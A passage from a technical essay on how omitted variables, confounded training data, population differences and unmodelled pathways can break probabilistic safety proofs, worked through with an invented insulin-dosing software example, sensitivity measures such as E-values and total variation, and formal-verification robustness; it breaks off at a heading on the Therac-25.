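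The analyst still has to define $M$. A common choice is to leave out one recorded variable at a time and see how far the estimate moves. If the drug study had two near-identical blood tests of kidney function, leaving out either one would change almost nothing, because the other contains nearly the same information, and kidney function would seem not to matter. Leaving out both tests avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to decide which variables to group.

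McClean and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could abuse this freedom by choosing weak variables for $M$ to make the critical multiple look impressive. The Darfur estimate, for example, survives a confounder three times as strong as gender but not one a fifth as strong as village, and a paper could accurately report either result alone.

Cinelli and colleagues worry that researchers will treat the robustness value as a test to pass, as many do with statistical significance. They want it to clarify what each side of an argument has to explain. Someone who defends the Darfur result has to explain why, given that the bombs were crude and the raids indiscriminate, no hidden factor could be more than twice as closely tied to injury as gender was. A critic who suspects that people near the village centre were hit more often has to explain why location would be that closely tied to injury.

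## Three ways an omitted variable can undermine a safety proof

The tools described so far all test a comparison between people who got a treatment and people who did not. A safety proof contains no such comparison, but an omitted variable can still make its limit on harm wrong:

- It may have influenced the decisions in the data from which the developers learned the world model.
- It may be more common among the system's users than among the people in the data.
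- The system may itself change the variable, along a route to harm that the world model lacks.

Sensitivity analysis works on confounded training data much as it does in a drug study, and researchers have adapted it to differences between populations. But for a missing route, the usual formulas give a bias of zero, no matter how large the omission is.

### Confounded training data

Suppose the developers of the insulin software learn its world model from hospital records. Doctors gave higher doses to patients whose bodies respond weakly to insulin, and often recognized them by signs that nobody wrote down. In a causal graph, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, the dose has an arrow to severe lows. Weak response affects the dose and also makes severe lows rarer, so it is a confounder with arrows to both. Once the software chooses the doses, the arrow from weak response to dose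 disappears, because the software has access only to the record.

Suppose half of the patients respond weakly, and large doses cause a severe low in 1% of the normal responders and in none of the weak ones. Doctors gave large doses to 90% of the weak responders and 10% of the normal responders, so one recipient in ten was a normal responder and the records show severe lows in 0.1% of recipients. Software that gave everybody a large dose would cause them in 0.5%. A proof based on the records would understate that risk by a factor of five.

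Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give the general formula. Write $s$ for the recorded state, $d$ for the dose, $s'$ for the next state and $U$ for the hidden variable, and let $\pi_b(d\mid s,U)$ be the probability with which the earlier decision makers chose $d$. Then

$$P_{\text{records}}(s'\mid s,d)=\frac{E_U\big[P(s'\mid s,d,U)\,\pi_b(d\mid s,U)\big]}{E_U\big[\pi_b(d\mid s,U)\big]},\qquad P_{\text{deployed}}(s'\mid s,d)=E_U\big[P(s'\mid s,d,U)\big].$$

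The first expression gives extra weight to the kinds of patient who tended to get dose $d$. If $\pi_b$ does not depend on $U$, it cancels and the two expressions agree. In Jing and Nakahira's smallest example, an action looks certain to be safe because earlier decision makers took it only when the hidden condition was favourable, but in deployment it is safe with probability 0.55.

They also simulated a car that had to stay within a varying speed limit for ten steps with at least 80% probability. The training data came from simulated drivers who braked harder when they saw that the road was slippery, but the sensors did not record slipperiness. A standard *safety certificate*, a condition that approves or rejects each proposed action, missed the target when it relied on these data. Their own certificate met it, but used an unbiased estimate of long-term safety supplied by the simulation.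 To get that estimate from real data, they suggest recording a variable through which the action has all of its influence. This corrects for the confounding without estimating how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) points out that the gap arises only if the earlier decision makers knew something that the records lack. Developers who learned from the logs of an older pump that set doses from recorded readings alone would not have this problem.

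If the developers cannot correct for the confounding, they can use the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that hidden characteristics change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. Had the other patients also got large doses, at most Λ × 0.1% of them would have had a severe low. Averaging the two halves gives a worst case of 0.05% × (1 + Λ). If the specification allows 0.2%, the proof holds only up to a critical Λ of 3. In the example the actual Λ is 9, because normal responders had odds of 1 to 9 of getting a large dose and patients overall had even odds, so the proof fails. A verifier that assumed Λ = 9 would have used a worst case of 0.5%, which is the true figure.

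### Many decisions in a row

The insulin software makes a thousand decisions, and each of the doctors' past decisions may have reflected unrecorded knowledge. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new decision rule would perform, using records of what others decided. The standard method weights each recorded sequence of decisions by how much more likely the new rule would have been to produce it than the doctors were. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) extends Rosenbaum's Γ to this setting. It assumes that hidden information changes the odds between any two actions by at most a factor of Γ at each step.

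The bias can then grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In a toy case from Namkoong and colleagues, a coin flip decides in advance whether an episode ends well, and the actions have no effect. The decision maker has seen the coin and is more likely to choose action 1 when the coin is favourable. Every action 1 in the record multiplies the odds that the coin was favourable by $\sqrt{\Gamma}$. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, the odds after ten 1s are $2^5$, or 32 to 1, so always taking action 1 seems to succeed 97% of the time when the true figure is 50%. Over a thousand doses, even a Γ of 1.01 would give odds of about 145 to 1. A hidden variable that never changes and influences every decision is the worst kind, but weak response to insulin is close to that.

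Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. Their main example is a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, and afterwards the staff follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. They generated data with a true Γ of 5 and compared a rule that always starts with antibiotics with one that never does. A simple bound, which shrinks every good outcome and inflates every bad one by the factor Γ, could tell the two rules apart only up to Γ = 1.75. Their tighter bound could do so up to 5.6, so the correct conclusion survived the actual confounding. (They call these critical values "design sensitivity", which for Rosenbaum means the ceiling that no sample size overcomes.)

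The single-decision assumption matters because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds that allow confounding at every decision stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5. Namkoong and colleagues add that beyond about ten steps, too few past sequences resemble what the new rule would do.

Kallus and Zhou's *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids the explosion in another way. It applies the marginal sensitivity model to processes that run indefinitely, and the economics survey describes the resulting bound as sharp, meaning that the paper's assumptions cannot yield a tighter one. One of those assumptions is that the hidden variable has no memory, so each step draws a fresh value. A stressful afternoon might fit this assumption, but a patient's weak response to insulin does not, because it lasts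 for years. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) handles hidden variables that stay fixed for a whole sequence, but it addresses a retrospective question, which is what would have happened to a particular patient under another rule.

Predictive control is closer to what a safety proof needs. A predictive controller uses a model to forecast the results of several possible action sequences and picks the best. *Off-policy Predictive Control with Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Marmarelis, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) limits the hidden confounding between whole sequences of future actions and states, which allows for confounders with memory. The limit gives sharp bounds on what each sequence would lead to, and the controller plans with those bounds. Tests on a wide variety of simulated random processes suggest that a calibrated sensitivity model helps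 controllers earn higher rewards. The bounds apply to a model's predictions, which a verifier also works with. But a higher average reward is weak evidence about one-in-a-million harms, and someone must still choose the limit on confounding.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid needing an expert's Γ. It trains a set of world models that all fit the records but differ in their assumptions about the hidden variable, and uses their disagreement to measure the possible bias. The result then depends on the modeller's choice of architecture and possible hidden variables instead of on Γ. Measuring a proxy for the hidden variable may be easier. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a simulated dosing task in which the best dose depends on a patient's hidden sensitivity to the drug. Across this and two similar tasks, a rule that also used a recorded proxy for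 the hidden variable earned about 65% more reward than one that ignored the proxy.

### A different population

Developers could avoid confounding by running a trial that assigns doses at random. Suppose they do, and some people also take another drug that strengthens insulin's effect. In the causal graph, this drug has an arrow to blood sugar but none to the dose. It also has a link to a new point, which marks whether a person belongs to the trial or to the software's users.

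Say that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 39 mg/dL without the other drug and by 59 with it, and that 5% of trial participants but 25% of users take it. The average effect is 40 in the trial and 44 among users. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* gives the gap as a product,

$$\tau_{\text{users}} - \tau_{\text{trial}} = \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is how much the omitted variable changes the treatment's effect (here 20) and $\Delta$ is the difference in how common it is (here 0.2). The trial estimate already adjusts for recorded differences between the two groups.

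As with ordinary omitted-variable bias, the units of the hidden variable drop out when partial R² replaces the raw quantities:

$$|\tau_{\text{users}}-\tau_{\text{trial}}| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_\tau}{s_S}\sqrt{R^2_\tau\,R^2_S}.$$

$R^2_\tau$ is the share of the variation in the treatment's effect that the omitted variable explains, and $R^2_S$ is the share of the variation in group membership that it explains, both after accounting for the recorded variables. $\sigma_\tau$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations of the parts of the effect and of membership that the recorded variables don't explain. Suppose that in the example $\sigma_\tau$ is 15 and the two groups are equally large, so that $s_S$ is 0.5. The other drug then explains 23% of the variation in the effect and 7.8% of the variation in membership, and the formula gives 4, as it should.

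Now suppose that the software's doses are safe as long as a unit lowers blood sugar by no more than 50. For a quarter of the users, a unit lowers it by 59. The bound doesn't rule this out because it limits only the average effect. The average would have to rise by 10 to reach 50, which requires a product of the two shares of 0.11, and the other drug's product is 0.018, about a sixth of that. But the developers claimed a limit for every kind of patient that their model covers, and a bound on the average can't establish that.

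The bound has weaknesses even for averages. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so the data do not determine $\sigma_\tau$. The paper suggests an upper limit, the square root of the sum of the outcome variances in the trial's two arms, but $\sigma_\tau$ can exceed it if patients who do best with the treatment tend to be those who would do worst without it. The formula also assumes that the omitted variable acts linearly and differs between the groups by the same amount at every value of the recorded variables. Otherwise, the true gap can exceed the bound. In simulations that met these assumptions, the interval always contained the true effect when the assumed $\beta$ was at least as large as the true value, and never did when it was smaller.

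Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, does not need such a model of how the omitted variable acts. She splits the bias into three components, each with a fixed range. Her test case is an American job-training experiment at 16 sites. She generalizes the programme's effect on earnings from the 636 women at the Omaha site to the 5,466 women at the other 15, and can compare the result with the effect at those sites. Developers of insulin software could do something similar with a trial in several hospitals, although the hospitals might all differ from patients' homes in the same way.

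The same variable can cause confounding in one project and a population difference in another. Road slipperiness confounded the data in Jing and Nakahira's simulation because the drivers reacted to it. If a machine had braked at random on dry desert roads, the data would have no confounding but would still be wrong for a rainy city. A reader raised this kind of worry about *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an online essay that argues for proofs that a car obeys formal driving rules. A car with perfect sensors might obey the rules and still crash because the road is more slippery than its braking-distance estimate assumes.

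### An unmodelled pathway

Many patients who use the insulin software come to trust it and stop checking their blood sugar. A falling level that they would have caught early then becomes a severe low. The causal graph has arrows from the software's recommendations to trust, from trust to checking, and from checking to severe lows. The developers' world model has only the arrow from dose to severe lows, and it assumes that patients check as often as they did in the data.

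Trust does not influence which dose the software recommends, so it is not a confounder. The developers wrote the software's rule, which uses only the record. Namkoong and colleagues explicitly assume this of any rule they evaluate, and Jing and Nakahira note that a deployed controller cannot depend on a variable it does not observe. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that, for the same reason, a system that learns from its own actions can answer "what if I had acted differently?" from ordinary conditional probabilities.

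Each tool therefore gives an uninformative result. Among patients with the same record, no hidden trait makes a given recommendation likelier, so Γ is 1 and the worst-case p-value equals the ordinary one. In Ding and VanderWeele's formula, $a$ is 1, so the bounding factor $ab/(a+b-1)$ is $b/b = 1$ even if the omitted variable multiplies the risk by a thousand. In the partial-R² formula, $R^2_D$ is 0, so the bias is 0 too. These results are correct because there is no confounding, but a developer who reported them as evidence that the proof was robust would badly mislead readers.

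The omitted-variable formula still applies to the missing pathway if we redefine its terms. In a regression, the bias is $\gamma\theta$, the confounder's effect on the outcome times its link with the treatment. For the missing pathway, let $\theta$ be the change in checking that the software causes and $\gamma$ the change in the risk of a severe low per unit of checking. If both relations are linear, the true effect equals the modelled effect plus $\gamma\theta$. The analyst must therefore add $\gamma\theta$ to the world model's estimate, whereas correcting a confounded estimate means subtracting it. An analyst who ignored that the software causes the change in checking, and treated their association as confounding, would remove a real harm from the estimate as if it were bias.

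"Strength with treatment" therefore means how strongly the system affects the missing variable, and "strength with outcome" means how strongly that variable affects harm. For a population difference, the first parameter is how strongly the variable is associated with population membership, and the second is how much it changes the treatment's effect.

| Omission | First link | Second link | Would randomizing the doses in the training data help? |
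|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | Hidden variable to past doses | Hidden variable to severe lows | Yes |
| Different population | Hidden variable with membership (trial or users) | Hidden variable to the effect of a dose | No |
| Unmodelled pathway | Software to missing variable | Missing variable to severe lows | Only if patients use the software at home long enough to change their habits |

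Once somebody has thought of the pathway, an experiment can measure its first link. The developers could give the software to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and count how often people in each half check. Researchers can't run such an experiment on a hidden confounder in old hospital records, because the doctors made their decisions years ago.

### When patients already checked less

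Checking is also a population difference. It changes the effect of a dose, since a large dose is more dangerous to someone who will not notice a fall, and it may be rarer among users than among the patients in the data. Suppose that 5% of the patients in the data rarely checked, but that 15% of the people who sign up for the software rarely check on the first day and 45% rarely check six months later.

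The formula $\beta\Delta$ works whichever label the developers use, provided that $\Delta$ is the full difference of 40 percentage points. But they would naturally compare the two groups before launch and find a difference of 10. The other 30 points appear only once people use the software. They also depend on its design, since people might trust a version with fewer alarms more and make fewer checks. A verifier that compared several dosing rules while holding $\Delta$ fixed would use the wrong value for most of them.

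A workable test is to ask which differences would remain if nobody had installed the software. Those are population differences, and the rest come from an unmodelled pathway. The 15% who rarely check on the first day are clearly a population difference. Classifying the later rise requires a comparison group, such as people on a waiting list. If the share who rarely check rises from 15% to 20% on the waiting list over the same six months, the software accounts for 25 points of the 30-point rise among users.

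The cause can be harder to trace when it lies in an institution. In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich cites Nancy Leveson's work on engineering accidents, which documents that complex systems tend to drift towards higher risk after deployment. He thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the organization that maintains the system. For example, a clinic might stop phoning patients whose readings have stopped arriving. This is a population difference if the government cut every clinic's budget, but an unmodelled pathway if the manager ended the calls because the software was doing so well. In the second case, the better the software performs, the more clinics will end their calls.

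## Computing how strong an unmodelled pathway must be to break a harm bound

The developers of the insulin software proved that, in their world model, a patient has at most a one-in-a-million chance of severe low blood sugar over 1,000 doses. The proof doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable in real life, so suppose a regulator would tolerate a chance of up to one in a thousand over the same 1,000 doses. The safety claim then fails if the true probability is above that limit, and the critical strength is that of the weakest unmodelled pathway that could raise the probability to the limit.

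Someone has to choose the tolerated limit on harm, $r = 10^{-3}$, because it has no natural point of failure like that of a drug study, where the drug has no effect. If the regulator tolerated only the proven limit, $q = 10^{-6}$, and the risk in the model were really that high, any missing pathway that added to the risk would break the claim, however weak it was. A critical strength for a proof therefore measures the margin between $q$ and $r$.

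The rest of this section expresses that margin on four scales. The figures are original calculations for the invented example, using inequalities that are published or easy to derive. No published proof appears to report such figures.

### How often the pathway opens and how often it does harm

Two probabilities describe a missing pathway in terms that a doctor could discuss. Let $p$ be the probability that the pathway becomes active at some time during the 1,000 doses, and $h$ the probability of a severe low if it does. Assume that the proven limit still holds whenever the pathway stays inactive. The true risk is then at most $ph + (1-p)q$, so the claim can fail only if

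$$ph + (1-p)\,q > r.$$

With these limits, the condition amounts to a product $ph$ of about 0.001.

| Chance that the pathway becomes active ($p$) | Least chance of a severe low when it is active ($h$) |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | none is enough |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Neither probability can exceed 1, so neither can fall below about 0.001, which is the counterpart of Cornfield's inequality. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be about 0.032, the counterpart of the E-value. Knowing only that one of them is above 0.032 is not enough to tell whether the bound breaks.

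The 25% row applies, for example, if the software leads a quarter of its users to trust it and stop checking their blood sugar. A severe low in only 0.4% of those users would then be enough to break the limit. Here $p$ is a share of users, so the calculation concerns the average user. For a patient who has already stopped checking, $p$ is 1 and the limit fails once the chance of a severe low reaches 0.1%.

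The risk from a second injection is easier to count by dose. If patients inject twice after a fraction $f$ of doses, and a double dose causes a severe low a fraction $g$ of the time, the risk over 1,000 doses is about $1{,}000\,fg$. The claim fails when $fg$ reaches about one in a million. This happens, for example, if patients double one dose in 1,000 and one double dose in 1,000 causes a severe low.

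Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove a version in which $h$ is 1. They study the software that stands between a language model and its tools and decides which of the model's proposed actions to carry out. Suppose that a system provably stays within safe limits as long as the proof's assumptions hold, and that at step $t$ some assumption fails with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, whatever has happened before. The chance of leaving the safe limits within $H$ steps is then at most

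$$\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{H-1}.$$

The failures need not be independent. If every failure counts as a harm, the insulin developers could tolerate an average $\varepsilon_t$ of up to one in a million.

Zhong and Zhu warn that each $\varepsilon_t$ needs a justification from outside the proof, which a frequency from one finite experiment does not provide. They also warn that a failure mode the modeller left out has no known probability by default. They call it a specification failure until somebody supplies a probabilistic model of it, and the simplest way to supply one is to choose $p$ and $h$.

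Several weak pathways can together produce as much risk as one strong pathway. Ten pathways, each with a 1% chance of becoming active and a 1% chance of then doing harm, can add up to a 0.001 probability of harm, although each chance is well below 3.2%.

### Probability ratios over a whole history

The next scale describes the error in the world model as a whole, without naming a pathway. Call everything that happens to a patient over the 1,000 doses a *history*: every reading, meal and dose, and any severe low. The world model gives each history a probability, and reality gives it another. Suppose that no history is more than $k$ times as likely in reality as in the model. Adding up the histories that contain a severe low gives

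$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \le k\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) \le kq.$$

The claim can fail only if $k$ is at least $r/q$, which is 1,000. In a world that attains this minimum, every harmful history is 1,000 times as likely as in the model, and every other history is very slightly less likely.

This is Cornfield's inequality with the real world as the exposed group, the world model as the unexposed group, and the history as the hidden cause. The history determines whether a severe low occurs, so its association with the outcome is as strong as possible, and the bounding factor reduces to its association with the exposure. Ding and VanderWeele derived that factor for epidemiology, and its application to a safety proof is new.

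A factor of 1,000 sounds out of reach. But a history contains 1,000 doses, and if the model is off by a factor $\lambda$ at each dose, the ratios multiply to as much as $\lambda^{1000}$. It takes only

$$\lambda = 1{,}000^{1/1{,}000} \approx 1.0069$$

to reach 1,000, an error of 0.7% in the probability of what happens next. The same multiplication made Namkoong and colleagues' bounds on hidden confounding grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

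The figure of 1.0069 is a minimum, and the real requirement depends on how many things have to go wrong:

- If each dose has its own one-in-a-billion chance of causing a severe low, the total is one in a million. Reality must make that chance 1,000 times as large, because only one unlikely event separates the patient from harm.
- If a severe low takes three bad doses in a row, making each of them ten times as likely is enough.
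- If it takes a bad outcome at every one of the 1,000 doses, each with probability 98.6% in the model, raising that figure to 99.3% is enough.

The last case is artificial. For insulin, where several doses can overlap in the body, one to a handful of bad doses seems more realistic, and the critical ratio per dose would then be far above 1.0069.

### Total variation and the length of the task

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A severe low is an event, so its true probability exceeds its probability in the model by at most this distance. If the proven limit is $10^{-6}$, the claim can fail only when the distance between the distributions of real and modelled histories is at least 0.000999, or about 0.001.

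A modeller is more likely to know the error of a single prediction than the error over a whole history. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error of a long forecast using the error at each step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the sharpest form, and their argument is short. Two distributions at total variation distance $\alpha$ have a share $1-\alpha$ of their probability in common. If the model's forecast of the next state is never off by more than $\alpha$, then at each step at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the existing overlap survives. After $T$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\alpha)^T$. For a harm that stays on the record once it has happened, this gives

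$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) \le 1-(1-\alpha)^T \le T\alpha.$$

Over 1,000 doses, the right-hand side reaches 0.001 when $\alpha$ is about one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues' footnote uses the same expression, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the world model is wrong at a step. The simulation lemma defines $\varepsilon$ precisely as the error of a single forecast, measured in total variation distance.

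The linear form $T\alpha$ is accurate only when its value is small. At an error of 0.001 per dose, it limits the error in the harm probability to 100%, while the sharper form limits it to 63%. At larger errors per dose, the linear limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

For small errors, the growth with task length cannot be avoided, as Lobel and Parr show with a pair of worlds that attains their bound. In one, a system in a good state stays there forever. In the other, it has a small fixed probability at each step of slipping into a bad state that it never leaves. Quite an ordinary missing pathway can produce this worst case, as when a model assumes that a stable patient remains stable but in reality each dose carries a tiny chance of disaster. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, since nobody can tighten the analysis further,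 any improvement has to come from the way developers train the model.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show how much data such accuracy can require. They design a *shield*, a monitor that replaces an AI system's risky actions with safer ones, and prove that a model with a total variation error of $\varepsilon'/H$ per step can estimate the risk over $H$ steps to within $\varepsilon'$. If the shield learns its model from data, their guarantee requires a number of observations for every combination of state and action that grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2$. For 1,000 doses and an error of 0.001, that factor is a trillion, before multiplying by the number of states. Testing for the harm itself takes far less data. If 3,000 patients completed their 1,000 doses without a severe low, the regulator could be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a thousand.

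The number of observations reaches a trillion because total variation counts every kind of error, including harmless ones. If real patients eat breakfast later than the model assumes, the distance between real and modelled histories may be close to 1, even though the risk of a severe low is unchanged. The developers can shrink the distance by leaving breakfast out of the history. But if they leave out everything except whether a severe low occurred, the distance is the difference in risk they wanted to know.

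### A declared tolerance in a published certificate

One recent certificate does include such a parameter. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) places a filter between an AI agent and its tools, and uses logs to bound the probability that the agent does something irreversible during a task. Its model reduces the agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and assumes that nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next.

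To allow for a failure of this assumption, they introduce a number $\eta$ that limits how much the next-state probabilities can differ between transcripts that look the same to the model. The difference is measured as twice the total variation distance. Over $T$ steps, the certified risk rises by at most $T\eta/2$. They describe $\eta$ as a declared tolerance, comparable to an engineer's allowance for unmodelled dynamics.

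Baheri and Wei do not compute a critical $\eta$, but one can be calculated from their figures. In a test on a small grid, the task lasts 16 steps, the risk budget is 0.10 and the certified risk is 0.072. The remaining 0.028 allows for an $\eta$ of at most 0.0035, which is the critical value. They also estimate $\eta$ from logs of the same grid and get 0.14, which is below the 0.17 that chance alone could produce. The estimate is therefore compatible with no dependence, but with that much noise, a true $\eta$ many times the critical value could go undetected.

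The exact worst-case risk on the grid is 0.009, and the certified bound is 0.072, so the true margin is about three times the margin used in the calculation. A critical strength computed from a proven bound can therefore understate how strong an unmodelled pathway the system could tolerate.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how surprising reality would be to someone who believed the model. It is the average, over real histories, of the logarithm of the ratio between true and modelled probability:

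$$D = \sum_{\text{histories}} P_{\text{true}}\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{true}}}{P_{\text{model}}}.$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. To find the least divergence that breaks the claim, split the histories into those with a severe low and those without. The divergence is the sum of a part due to the changed probability of a severe low and a part due to changes within each group. The second part is never negative, and it is zero if reality rescales all the histories in a group by the same factor. The critical value is therefore

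$$r\ln\frac{r}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q},$$

which is 0.0069 − 0.0010, or about 0.006 nats. Divergence adds up over steps, so this allows an average of about six millionths of a nat per dose.

On average, each patient's history would shift the odds against the model by a factor of $e^{0.006}$, or 1.006, so it would take about 500 patients to reach odds of 20 to 1. In practice, 500 would often be too few, because nearly all the evidence comes from the rare severe lows. If the true risk is one in a thousand, there is a 60% chance of seeing none in 500 patients.

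### Why one proof looks both strong and fragile

The critical ratio of 1,000 makes the proof look very robust and the critical distance of 0.001 makes it look very fragile, though both describe the same margin. The ratio is the tolerated risk divided by the proven risk, and the distance is the tolerated risk minus the proven risk. When both risks are small, the ratio can be enormous while the distance is tiny. The smoking figures raised the same difficulty.

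The two scales also disagree about whether a better proof helps. Keep the tolerated risk at one in a thousand and change only the proven limit:

| Proven limit | $p$ and $h$, if equal | Probability ratio | Total variation | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.3% | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in a million | 3.2% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.2% | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
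| Impossible | 3.2% | infinite | 0.001 | infinite |

Tightening a proven harm bound from one in a million to one in a billion lets developers report a thousandfold gain on the ratio scale, but it adds practically no protection against harm from patients injecting twice. Once the proven limit is well below the tolerated one, the missing pathway alone uses up nearly all the allowed risk, and the only ways to gain room are to model that pathway or make it rarer.

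### When the model makes harm impossible

Some verifiers prove that a harm never happens. In the last row of the table, the model gives a severe low zero probability, and multiplying zero by any finite ratio leaves zero. If severe lows do occur, the divergence is infinite, because it includes the logarithm of a division by zero. At any finite strength, both scales therefore cover only realities that reweight the outcomes the model allows, and none of these can break the proof. Measured by the product $ph$ or the total variation distance, the proof still breaks at about 0.001.

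Baheri and Wei simulated a file system in which an agent could do harm by two routes, one of which was to delete files and then send a message. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that took neither route and built five filters from the logs. One filter treated the estimated probabilities as exact, so it gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, certified zero risk and allowed every action. An adversarial controller then did harm in all 200 repetitions.

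Their own filter treats an action as maximally uncertain in any state where the logs never show it. It forbade 4.2% of state-action pairs, and the adversary did no harm. But the filter considers only the next states that the engineer lists as possible. Listing a state that can't occur only loosens the certificate, but omitting one that can occur breaks the guarantee.

The problem remains even when the proven limit is positive. The insulin model allows severe lows, but it assumes that patients inject each dose once, so every history with a second injection has probability zero and the ratio for those histories is infinite. A regulator who decided that a ratio of 1,000 was implausible would have considered only how the modelled causes of a severe low could be more common than the developers thought.

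Swapping truth and model in the divergence makes the critical value finite, at about 0.001 nats, whether the proven limit is one in a million or zero. But the swapped divergence averages over the histories in the model, so an outcome the model omits affects it only by lowering the probability of the others.

### Matching the scale to the fault

Probability ratios work well when the model includes the right kinds of patient but in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example, 5% of trial participants but 25% of users took a drug that strengthens insulin's effect. No kind of patient is more than five times as common among users as in the trial, so if the model has the right risk for each kind, the true risk is at most five times the proven one, or five in a million. The proof easily withstands this fault. If nobody in the trial had taken the drug, and the model had no such patients, the ratio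 would be infinite and would no longer limit the risk. The developers would then have to treat the drug as a missing pathway, with $p$ at 25% and a critical $h$ of 0.4%.

Confounded training data can also produce a ratio of five, for example if normal responders made up half of all patients but only a tenth of those who got large doses. That ratio applies to one decision, but if the same hidden trait distorts the records of every dose, the errors can multiply, and the developers need the ratio over the whole history.

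For an unmodelled pathway that someone can name, $p$ and $h$ are the natural choice because both describe patients. Total variation covers pathways that nobody has named, but it also counts harmless errors. Divergence suits a learned model with many small errors spread over its predictions, because probabilistic models are usually trained to reduce it. The training data need to resemble the situations that the software will create, and even then a low average error is weak evidence about an outcome that the data never contained.

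### When the E-value applies unchanged

Developers may also make the comparative claim that their verified software lowers the risk of severe lows by some factor. Suppose that, a year after its release, severe lows are a quarter as common among its users as among patients with similar records who do not use it. This comparison is open to ordinary confounding, because careful patients may be more likely to choose the software and would have fewer severe lows anyway.

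Because the software appears to protect, the link with the treatment becomes the largest factor by which any level of the confounder is more common among the untreated. A fourfold reduction gives an E-value of

$$4+\sqrt{4\times 3}\approx 7.5.$$

To explain away the whole benefit, carelessness would have to be about 7.5 times as common among non-users and raise the risk about 7.5-fold, though one of these links could be weaker if the other were stronger. If the developers claim only that the software at least halves the risk, the observed reduction is twice what the claim requires, and the E-value falls to $2+\sqrt{2}$, about 3.4.

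The formula needs no adjustment because the comparison uses what happened to real users. Some of them injected twice and some stopped checking, and the count already includes any severe lows that followed. The E-value does not apply to a fourfold reduction that the developers derive inside their world model, because the model's risk with the software would still leave out the second injections.

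## How formal verification already measures tolerance to a wrong environment model

Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Engineers use it mostly on software and machines much simpler than a medical AI. The proofs depend on a model of the environment, such as what a nurse will type or whether a network loses messages. Since 2020, several research groups have started from a verified system and computed how far its environment can depart from the model before the property fails. For systems without probabilities, the result is a set of tolerable changes rather than a single number.

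### Adding transitions to the environment

A *transition system* has a set of states $Q$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of transitions $R$. Each transition is a triple $(q, a, q')$, meaning action $a$ can lead from state $q$ to state $q'$. One transition system describes the environment. A controller blocks certain actions at certain times, and the proof shows that no remaining sequence of actions reaches a forbidden state.

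The insulin software fits into a toy version with four states:

- **Clear:** no insulin is active and no dose is due.
- **Shown:** the software is showing a dose.
- **Active:** insulin from one dose is at work.
- **Overdose:** the patient has too much insulin. This state is forbidden.

The model has three transitions. *Show* leads from Clear to Shown, *inject* leads from Shown to Active, and *four hours pass* leads from Active to Clear. After showing a dose, the software blocks *show* until four hours have passed. It can't block the other two actions. The proof is easy because no transition in the model leads to Overdose.

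Reality may contain transitions that the model lacks. A *deviation* $d$ is a set of such transitions, and the deviated environment has the transitions $R \cup d$. The deviation is *robust* if the property still holds in the deviated environment under the same controller. Only additions matter, because removing a transition from a safe system cannot make it unsafe.

| Added transition | What it represents | Does the property survive? |
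|---|---|---|
| Shown, *inject*, Shown | The pen jams and delivers nothing | Yes |
| Active, *inject*, Overdose | The patient injects twice | No |
| Active, *four hours pass*, Active | The insulin lasts longer than expected | Yes, on its own |
| Active, *show*, Overdose | The patient sees a new dose too early and takes it | Yes, on its own |

The last two are harmless only when they occur separately. A patient who would take an early dose is safe as long as the software never shows one. But if the insulin can last longer than four hours, the software will show a new dose while the old one is still active, and the patient will take it.

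The tolerable transitions therefore don't form one set. The *robustness* of a system, usually written $\Delta$, is the collection of its largest robust deviations. For the four transitions in the table, $\Delta$ has two members: the jammed pen with the slow insulin, and the jammed pen with the early dose. In the full calculation, four states and three actions allow 48 triples, of which 45 are not yet in the model, so there are $2^{45}$ possible deviations, about 35 trillion.

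### The Therac-25

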